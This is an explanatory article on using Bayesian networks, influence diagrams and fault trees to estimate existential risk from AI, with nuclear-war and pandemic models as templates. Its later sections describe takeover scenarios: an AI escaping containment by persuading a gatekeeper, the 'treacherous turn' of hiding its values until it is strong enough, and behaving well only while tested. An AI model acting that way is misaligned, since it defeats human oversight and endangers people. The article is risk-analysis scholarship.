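# Bayesian Network and Influence Diagram Models of Existential Risk from AI

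## How a probability graph turns an argument about AI risk into a number

Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are graphs for reasoning about uncertain events. Doctors use them in diagnosis and engineers use them to trace faults. Since 2016, several research groups have used them or similar graphs to model existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.

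People who think the existential risk from AI is substantial usually have a long argument for it. Someone has to build a system powerful enough to be dangerous, the system has to pursue goals its makers did not intend, the people in charge have to miss the problem or fail to fix it, and so on. Sceptics reject different steps, and two people who both put the risk at 10% may have different reasons. Anyone who draws the argument as a graph has to write down each step, decide which steps depend on which others, and put a probability on each one. The overall risk can then be calculated by arithmetic, with the same rules for a graph of three nodes as for one of fifty.

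### Nodes, arrows and tables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized Bayesian networks. His *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* describes them as directed acyclic graphs, meaning that every link has a direction and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. The nodes represent variables, such as the temperature of a device or whether an event occurs. The links represent causal influences, and conditional probabilities give their strength. Several of the AI risk models use arrows more loosely, for any case in which learning about one thing changes the probability of another.

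Here is a small network with three yes-or-no nodes.

- M: a developer deploys a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose objectives differ from what its developers intended.
- W: people see a warning, for instance an incident in which engineers catch the system hiding what it does.
- C: a catastrophe follows.

One arrow runs from M to W, because a misaligned system is more likely to produce a warning. Another runs from M to C. A third runs from W to C, because people who have seen a warning might act in time. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates.

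Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). M has no parents, so its table has one number, 0.2. W has one parent, so its table has two numbers, 0.5 if M is true and 0.1 (the probability of a false alarm) if M is false. C has two parents, so its table has four numbers. If M is true, the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 without a warning and 0.1 with one. If M is false, the probability is zero with or without a warning.

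To get from the tables to an answer, list every way things could turn out and multiply. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, give the rule for a tree of possibilities, where the probability of a path is the product of the values along its branches. For this network the rule is

P(M, W, C) = P(M) × P(W | M) × P(C | M, W)

where the vertical bar means "given". In general, the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product, over all the nodes, of each node's probability given its parents:

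P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution, which is the full list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Here there are eight outcomes, and the two with a catastrophe but no misaligned system have probability zero.

| Misaligned system deployed | Warning | Catastrophe | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
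| yes | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| yes | no | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
| no | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.08 |
| no | no | no | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.72 |

Catastrophe occurs in two of these rows, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03, so P(C) is 0.04, or 4%.

In a real model, the 0.2 that went in at the top would be someone's judgment, because there is no record of past deployments of dangerously misaligned superhuman systems from which to count a frequency. Using judgment was part of the original idea. Pearl (1986) described the knowledge behind such inferences as mostly judgmental, but still called probability theory a natural place to start. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on automating the construction of these models, takes the same position on AI. It defines a probability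 as a measure of how strongly it is rational to believe something, so a person can assign one to an event that has never happened.

### What a warning does to the estimate

Suppose people now see a warning. The rows without one drop out of the table, which leaves three rows with a total probability of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.18. Catastrophe accounts for 0.01 of that, so

P(C | W) = 0.01 / 0.18 ≈ 0.056

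Seeing a warning raises the risk of catastrophe from 4% to about 5.6%, even though in the tables a warning makes catastrophe less likely when the system is misaligned. The warning is evidence of misalignment, and it raises the probability of M from 20% to about 56%. It also gives people a chance to respond, which cuts the risk from a misaligned system from 30% to 10%. With these numbers, the first effect is larger. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4 instead of 0.1, a warning would be much weaker evidence of misalignment, and seeing one would lower the risk to about 2.4%.

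If no warning comes, the same procedure gives 0.03 / 0.82, or about 3.7%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the original 4%, because a forecaster who expects to raise their estimate whether or not a warning comes should already have a higher estimate.

People in this field often call a question a *crux* if its answer would considerably change someone's view of the final outcome. M is a crux in this network because learning that it is true raises the risk to 20%, while learning that it is false lowers it to zero. Whether a warning appears matters much less, since the answer moves the estimate by less than two percentage points in either direction.

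The arrows an author leaves out matter as much as those included. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* explains that missing arrows represent assumptions of conditional independence, meaning that once the values of certain nodes are known, others add no further information. If we delete the arrow from W to C and set the risk from a misaligned system at 20% whether or not anyone sees a warning, P(C) is still 4%. But a warning now raises it to about 11% instead of 5.6%, because the warning still suggests misalignment and no longer lowers the risk from a misaligned system.

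Missing arrows also make large networks practical. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and describing them without a graph takes 1,023 probabilities. If no node has more than two parents, 35 are enough. The small network above needs seven numbers either way, because an arrow connects every pair of its nodes. The reduction disappears quickly as a node gains parents. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 rows, which is too many to fill in carefully.

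### AND gates and OR gates

Some models of AI risk are fault trees, an older kind of diagram from safety engineering. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts estimated the chance of catastrophic failure in a nuclear plant by breaking it into smaller events, each with its own probability. They also used event trees, which start with an initial mishap and work forward through the successes and failures of each safety system.

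Logic gates join the levels of a fault tree. An event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens. With an OR gate, one of the events below is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, also list NOT gates, which reverse a condition. In a Bayesian network, a gate is a conditional probability table that contains only zeros and ones. The table for an AND gate has a 1 only where every parent is true, and the table for an OR gate has a 0 only where every parent is false.

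A single AND gate can represent the invented example, with catastrophe happening if a developer deploys a misaligned system AND nobody stops it in time. If each has a probability of 0.2 and we treat them as independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.04, the same 4% as before. But this version leaves out the warning, so it gives no way to revise the figure when a warning arrives.

The probabilities these diagrams produce depend on whether the events in them are independent. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of deploying a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so (an OR gate) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, and the chance that both do (an AND gate) is 4%. If they instead use the same training method, with the same flaw, so that they fail together or not at all, both results become 20%. The shared cause lowers the OR result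 and multiplies the AND result by five, even though each developer's own chance of failure is still 20%.

A modeller can fix this in a Bayesian network by adding a node for the shared training method, with an arrow to each developer. Jackson and colleagues consider this handling of dependence one of the main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI risk. They give the example of a cyberattack in several stages, where a later stage can succeed only if the earlier ones have. The other advantage they name is that the network can be updated with new results from capability tests, red-team exercises (in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave) or real incidents, just as it was with the warning above.

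### Adding choices and values

The example so far includes no decisions. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for choices and for the value of outcomes. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date its invention to the mid-1970s. A decision node has no probability because someone chooses its value. A value node scores the outcomes in money, lives or whatever else the decision-maker cares about, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected score.

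Let the developer in the example decide whether to pay for better monitoring. Monitoring raises the chance of a warning from a misaligned system from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the rate of false alarms alone. (These numbers are invented too.) The decision node has an arrow to W, and the choice determines which table W uses. Without monitoring the risk is 4%. With it the risk is

0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.024

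or 2.4%. If the value node counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2.4, and monitoring is worth buying at any price below 1.6 units.

That result depends entirely on the arrow from W to C. Without that arrow, nobody acts on a warning, so monitoring leaves the risk unchanged at 4%.

Arrows into a decision node show what the person knows when choosing. If the developer could wait to see whether a warning appeared before deciding whether to withdraw the system, an arrow would run from W to that decision.

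### The main models, 2016 to 2026

In April 2016, Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH, a fault tree of the ways a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an informal map of the hypotheses disputed among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In April 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divided one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. That July, Davidmanheim (2021) began publishing a much larger map that built on Cottier and Shah's, in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The team published its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a year later. The MTAIR team also put Carlsmith's argument into software that could calculate with it.

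Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about extinction from AI, and arranged the answers in simplified Bayesian networks (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The AMTAIR project, described in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, then set out to automate the slow work of turning written arguments into graphs. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues used a workshop of 22 experts to list the remaining unsolved problems. They also compared two current proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that uses a Bayesian network to set thresholds for acceptable risk.

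These projects differ in the kind of AI whose arrival they model. MTAIR models the path to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and which make and carry out plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what power over humans would let them do.

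### What the builders want from them

The most obvious use of these models is to estimate a risk. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but held that their model could be used for quantitative risk analysis once someone supplied them. Regulators have since given companies a reason to want such estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, which the Code does not specify.

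Other builders care less about the total than about locating disagreement. Carlsmith gave an overall figure but wrote that his main hope was to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, and the MTAIR team wanted to gather scattered disputes into one coherent presentation. The invented network shows why this might help. One person gives misaligned deployment a probability of 0.2, and catastrophe a probability of 0.2 if it happens. Another gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 4%. They would disagree about nearly every new piece of evidence, but a survey that collected only the final number would record the same answer for both. People with very different totals may also want to know which step divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that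 brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger.

The graphs are also meant for comparing actions, as with the monitoring decision above. Barrett and Baum added possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to ASI-PATH as decision nodes. They argued that even a model with no numbers could guide people towards actions that reduce the risk. The MTAIR team intended a more quantitative use. Someone deciding whether to back a particular approach to alignment could change the assumption about how fast computer hardware improves, rerun the model, and see whether the investment still looked worthwhile.

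## Models of nuclear war and pandemics that served as templates

Until the late 1960s, American regulators defended nuclear reactors mainly by arguing that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. Then engineers realised that a melting core in a large reactor might break through the barriers. Regulators now had to show that a meltdown was very unlikely, but too few serious accidents had happened to estimate how often one would occur.

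The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated the chance of rare reactor accidents from the failure rates of individual parts, such as pumps and valves. These parts fail often enough, in reactors and other industrial plants, for engineers to count the failures. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, independently of each other, an engineer can estimate the chance of losing both at one in a million without ever having seen it happen.

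Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had also found that most of the danger came from small, ordinary failures rather than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 began with such ordinary failures. Despite the dispute over the method's first results, American regulators later used it to set a target of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

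Later analysts applied the same method to nuclear war and to pandemics that start in laboratories. Both resemble AI risk more than reactor accidents do, because people make the decisive choices and the final steps have few or no precedents.

### From a false alarm to a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. Barrett and Baum later built ASI-PATH, the fault tree for AI risk.

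Barrett and colleagues took the steps from the American early-warning system's existing procedure. When one kind of sensor, a satellite or a radar, picks up a possible missile, operators call a missile display conference to investigate. If the other kind of sensor confirms the signal, they call a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a missile attack conference and brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before incoming warheads make a coordinated reply impossible. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian procedure was roughly equivalent.

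Records of the early steps show that from 1977 to 1983 the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. As far as is publicly known, it has never held a missile attack conference. Russia reached the equivalent stage in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a possible submarine-launched missile and its leaders decided not to respond.

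Nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so the last step has no failure rate. For steps like this, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and then updated on the number of times, n, that the event could have happened and did not. The resulting distribution for the probability p is

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

and its average is 1/(n + 2). They counted the Norwegian rocket as one opportunity to launch during a period of low tension, so n is 1 and the average probability of a launch is one third. For a crisis they found no applicable case at all. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) therefore gives that probability as anything from 0 to 1, with an average of one half.

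The full model ran 10,000 random draws from ranges like these, but the low-tension branch is simple enough to approximate by hand with averages:

- Three of the seven recorded years had two threat assessment conferences and four had none, which averages to 0.86 a year. Two countries make 1.7.
- Over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, that comes to about 63 serious false alarms. If none of them went further, the formula gives each new one a 1 in 65 chance of reaching the leaders. (This counts the 1995 incident only at the next step.)
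- Once an alarm reaches the leaders, they launch with probability one third.

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009

That is about 0.9% a year. The full model gave an average of 2% a year, and roughly half of that came from periods of low tension.

The other half came from crises, which are rare. Barrett and colleagues took 2% as the most likely annual chance of a US-Russian crisis, with a range from 0 to 6%, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. But in a crisis the military needs less evidence to believe it is under attack. An alarm from a single sensor can be enough if operators fail to explain it in time, and single-sensor alarms are far more common. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). The chance is about 1% if explaining takes an average of 3.5 minutes and leaders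 have 16 minutes to decide. If the suspected missile comes from a submarine just off the coast, there is almost no time to decide, and the chance is close to 100%.

The model's 90% range for the annual probability of war ran from 0.02% to 7%. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version in which leaders never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, as several earlier analysts had assumed. This change halved the average from 2% to 1%, and lowered the median from 0.9% to 0.3% and the bottom of the range to 0.001%. The only direct evidence on that assumption is the 1995 incident, in which the leaders did not launch.

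If serious false alarms had always been half as frequent, the risk in the hand calculation would fall only from 0.88% to 0.85%. With fewer harmless alarms on record, there is less evidence that alarms are harmless, so the formula assigns a higher risk to each new one. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in the full model, where the risk fell by less than the false-alarm rate did.

The model's comparison of policies is more convincing than its estimate of total risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, leaders would have more time to decide. The median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% in the version without peacetime launches. Keeping both countries' forces at lowered alert half the time would reduce the median less, to 0.5% and 0.1% respectively. The submarine policy therefore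 does better whether or not leaders might launch in peacetime, but this ranking still depends on the rest of the model, including the assumption that neither side could tell when the other had lowered its alert.

The historical record is only a weak check on any of these numbers. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting, at 95% confidence, an annual probability above 8%. The chance of getting through those years without such a war would be 47% at an annual risk of 2% and 93% at 0.2%, so the record favours the lower figure by only a factor of two.

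### How close the near misses came

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman had modeled a shorter chain of events in 2008, and he explained it again for students in Hellman (2012), *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, so his result is a lower bound on the total risk.

He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. One of them did, in 1962. He used 10% to 50% for the probability that a crisis like that leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the probability that this becomes a full-scale war.

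Low end: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

High end: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

This gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman compared that with the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

The first two numbers come from history, though from only three events. The other two come from opinion, and the people best placed to judge the Cuban missile crisis disagreed. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because none of Kennedy's advisers knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and they gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to distrust the 1% figure, but it doesn't establish whether the right number is 10% or 50%. Hellman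 used that range for each of the last two steps, which accounts for the whole 25-fold spread in the answer.

Hellman also made a broader estimate, that deterrence has about a 1% chance per year of failing from any cause. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that their own median was about the same. This agreement provides less support than an independent estimate would, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman. Their figure also covers only false alarms, so if both estimates were right, deliberate attacks and other causes would add almost no risk.

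Hellman's later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that near misses can make up for some of the missing data. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concordes had been bursting tyres at least ten times as often as ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the bursts had penetrated a tank. An analyst could have found the first two steps in the maintenance records and estimated the rest from fuel fires on other aircraft.

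In modelling nuclear war, it is hard to decide how far each past incident went along the chain of events leading to war. During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thought that, if those accounts are right, 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites another account, in which the captain lost his temper but the submarine never came close to firing, so the probability depends on which account the modeller believes.

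Baum and colleagues had much more material than Hellman. They mapped 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, including deliberate first strikes, escalation from conventional wars, and false alarms. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, one of which was the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War. They still declined to give a probability. Experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and Baum and colleagues thought any estimate at that stage would involve considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong. Barrett and Baum had also declined to give one with ASI-PATH two years earlier.

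### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one of the laboratories, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Supporters hoped the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, but critics worried that a laboratory worker would catch such a virus and pass it on.

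In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a widespread outbreak. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5% to 60% for the probability that one infected worker starts a widespread outbreak, based on models of how outbreaks take hold.

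Low end: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

High end: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

Each year that one laboratory does this research would carry a risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% of starting a pandemic. The estimated death toll of such a pandemic is between 2 million and 1.4 billion. At a risk of 0.1%, that is an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that accidents in other laboratories, with other microbes, were a poor guide to the risk in his own, which had stricter containment, vaccinated staff, and plans for quarantine and antiviral drugs. Allowing for these precautions, he concluded that a dangerous escape should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

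Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is equivalent to once in 10,000 years of work by one laboratory. Fouchier's is about three million times smaller. Crediting each of six or seven precautions with cutting the risk tenfold is enough to produce a gap of this size, even if the two sides don't disagree about any single fact by a factor of a million. But some of the precautions would probably fail together. A worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, and then neither quarantine nor antivirals will help.

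In forecasting terms, Lipsitch and Inglesby took the outside view at the first step, estimating from a class of similar cases, while Fouchier took the inside view, estimating from the workings of one laboratory. Fouchier was right that the class was a rough fit, but no laboratory has been open long enough to test a figure like one in 33 billion years. Under the rule that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear launches, ten years without an infection would give an average risk of 1 in 12 for the next year. That is surely too high for a careful laboratory, so a short record without infections establishes little by itself.

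Both sides also had to guess how the virus would behave in people, because results from ferrets might not apply to humans and nobody was going to run the experiment that would settle the question. Laboratory accident records could narrow the first number in the chain, but not the second.

### The records available for AI

The table compares what modellers could count in each field with what they had to judge.

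| Field | Inputs with records | Inputs that depend on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Failure rates of pumps, valves and other components | Which combinations of failures to include, and whether they share a cause |
| Inadvertent nuclear war | False alarms from 1977 to 1983; a handful of crises | Whether leaders would launch on a false alarm |
| Laboratory-made influenza | Infections per laboratory-year | Whether an altered strain would spread in people, and how many it would kill |
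| Catastrophe from advanced AI | Capability tests, red-team exercises and incidents with existing systems | Whether far more capable systems would seek power, whether people could stop them, and whether the harm would be permanent |

Even where AI has incident records, they go out of date faster than records in the other fields. A reactor component can stay much the same for decades. Barrett and colleagues assumed that false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2012. They acknowledged that this might be wrong, but the basic arrangement of satellites and radars had not changed. AI developers replace their systems with more capable ones within months, so an incident rate for today's systems will soon apply only to systems that are out of use, while arguments about catastrophe mostly concern their successors.

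The nuclear modellers could also take their steps from an existing procedure. Staff at the warning centre call threat assessment conferences, so the modellers could ask how often that happens and how often it leads to the next stage. No such procedure exists on the way to an AI catastrophe, so the person drawing the graph has to decide what the steps are, and two people can divide the same story in different ways. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that reactor methods in general work when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for a general-purpose AI system whose reasoning is opaque and whose mistakes can look like correct answers.

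Near misses might provide evidence about AI risk, as Hellman hoped they would for nuclear war. For example, an AI system hiding its behaviour from its developers or breaking out of a test environment would be evidence about the early steps of a possible catastrophe. But someone would still have to judge how close the incident came to disaster. Historians still disagree about how close one submarine incident came to disaster during the Cuban missile crisis, more than sixty years ago.

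The methods also rely on failures happening more or less at random, as when a pump breaks down whether or not an inspector is watching. The nuclear model included one cause of false alarms that could violate this assumption, a terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a US-Russian crisis, but warned that this might be false. The same problem would be central to a model of misaligned AI. If a system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the testing stops, good test results provide much less evidence about the risk than a pump's record of working would.

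Some researchers have responded by asking for less precision. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Anna Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts methods for assessing reactor risk to AI. Assessors trace routes from a system's capabilities to possible harms, recording their assumptions as they go. They then place each risk in a broad band instead of calculating a probability from past failures, as a reactor engineer would.

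## Fault trees of AI catastrophe

The top event of the ASI-PATH fault tree is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum left "major global catastrophe" mostly undefined, though human extinction would qualify. They assumed for the model, without endorsing the idea, that humanity losing control of its future would not be a catastrophe in itself.

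Just below the top, an AND gate joins two requirements. The ASI must gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for it to take over the world, and it must then act in a way that causes the catastrophe. Each requirement has three conditions below it, and AND gates join those too, so the catastrophe needs all six:

1. An AI can, in principle, reach superintelligence by improving itself.
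2. People build a "seed AI", the system that starts this process.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The model covers only recursive self-improvement, in which each AI creates a more intelligent successor through better hardware or software. It leaves out artificial superintelligence (ASI) that people build directly. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) includes that route in a simpler tree, where an OR gate joins the two routes to ASI.

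### The branches below the six conditions

Any one of several projects could produce a seed AI. Engineers might build a system with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research, or a system that copies part of the human brain. They could also emulate a whole brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and then running the model. Barrett and Baum added "other" nodes for designs nobody has thought of.

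Containment covers limits on the AI's self-improvement and restrictions on the finished artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI may improve itself too fast for people to intervene (a "hard takeoff") or more slowly (a "soft takeoff"). Containment of the ASI fails if nobody restricts it or if it escapes, perhaps by persuading a human gatekeeper to let it out.

Barrett and Baum describe the gate between these two kinds of containment inconsistently. They write that containment fails if either kind fails, then restate this as the AI taking off and nobody containing the result. They define containment as anything that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so it should fail only if both kinds fail, which makes the gate an AND gate. If each kind independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

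They had more trouble modelling attempts to make an AI's goals safe, and drew that branch in two ways. One version sorts failures by approach. Developers might try to prove mathematically that the goals are safe before launch, train the AI towards safe goals while it improves, or try something else. Each approach can fail because nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has 30 nodes at the bottom.

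The other version is organized by safety measure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI (safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else) and take a fifth kind during takeoff. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one working measure would be enough or all would be needed, so they labelled the gates "AND/OR?". If each of the five has an independent 50% chance of failing and one working measure is enough, the chance of failing to make the goals safe is 3%. If all five have to work, it is 97%. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each combination of gates. If these two cases are equally likely, the average chance of failure is 50%, but that figure mostly reflects ignorance about how goal safety works.

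### Bostrom and Goertzel on the same tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) first put numbers into ASI-PATH in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, which used the model to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. ASI-PATH draws heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Goertzel had criticised in print. Baum and colleagues found that the two men differed on three of the model's six conditions, and they set the probabilities of the other three to 1.

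On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that is still weak realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew its real values, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that keeping up such a deception is hard, and that an AI would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". It would warn people earlier, while the AI is easier to contain.

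On whether people can make an AI's goals safe, Bostrom argues that it is easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than anything like human values. Goertzel, following the researcher Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts. But he doesn't expect learning them to be extraordinarily difficult, because AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things.

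Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether an AI would improve its own goals. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps pursuing them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, though he concedes that values this abstract could permit things people would find abhorrent.

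Baum and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, trying to be faithful to each man's arguments. They also weighted the two positions by how plausible they found each, assuming that one or the other was correct.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
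| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| All three (catastrophe) | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

The totals for Bostrom and Goertzel differ by a factor of five, mostly because of the two disputes about goals. The treacherous turn contributes little to the gap. Baum and colleagues put the two men only ten percentage points apart on containment, because spotting an AI's bad values is just one part of containing it. They gave Goertzel's view more weight on this point, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. If someone now more worried about deception reversed the weights on containment, the combined risk would rise only from 25% to 29%.

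Baum and colleagues had little confidence in the 25%. They thought it was probably too high, partly because they had assumed that someone would build a seed AI. The other numbers were quick estimates, and if one of them should have been far lower, the risk could be several orders of magnitude smaller. They also noted that both men could be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

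Their method also treats the three disputes as unrelated. Giving both men equal weight on every condition produces a risk of 26%. If instead one of them is right about all three, and each is equally likely to be right, the risk is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

### Outcomes with and without a catastrophe

ASI-PATH stops at the catastrophe and does not ask whether humanity could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible failures from October 2026, make recovery a separate question. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that cannot be reversed, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They then divide the total risk in two:

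P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

E means that at least one of the three outcomes happens. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, which the analyst has to specify. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if C happens. The last term covers existential outcomes that happen without C. For example, institutions might hand over decisions to AI systems one by one, each time for a good reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

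In an example with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, an 80% chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens, and a 3% chance that an existential outcome occurs without a catastrophe. The total existential risk is 2% + 3%, or 5%, so an analyst who modelled only the catastrophe would miss more than half of it. Halving the chance of catastrophe would lower the total only to 4%, because the risk from gradual disempowerment would not change.

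Under ASI-PATH's assumption about loss of control, gradual disempowerment would not count as a catastrophe. Neither would a takeover by an ASI that treated people well, although Sienicki and Sienicki would call such a takeover existential if people permanently lost any meaningful say in their future. Two analysts could agree on every step of a scenario like this and still report different risks because they chose different top events.

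Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any term in the equation, which follows from the definition of conditional probability and so holds whatever the risk is. The split is still useful because each term needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster bears on P(C), but it does not establish that the damage would be permanent. Even a society that has failed to recover after fifty years might recover later.

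### Necessary conditions and missing routes

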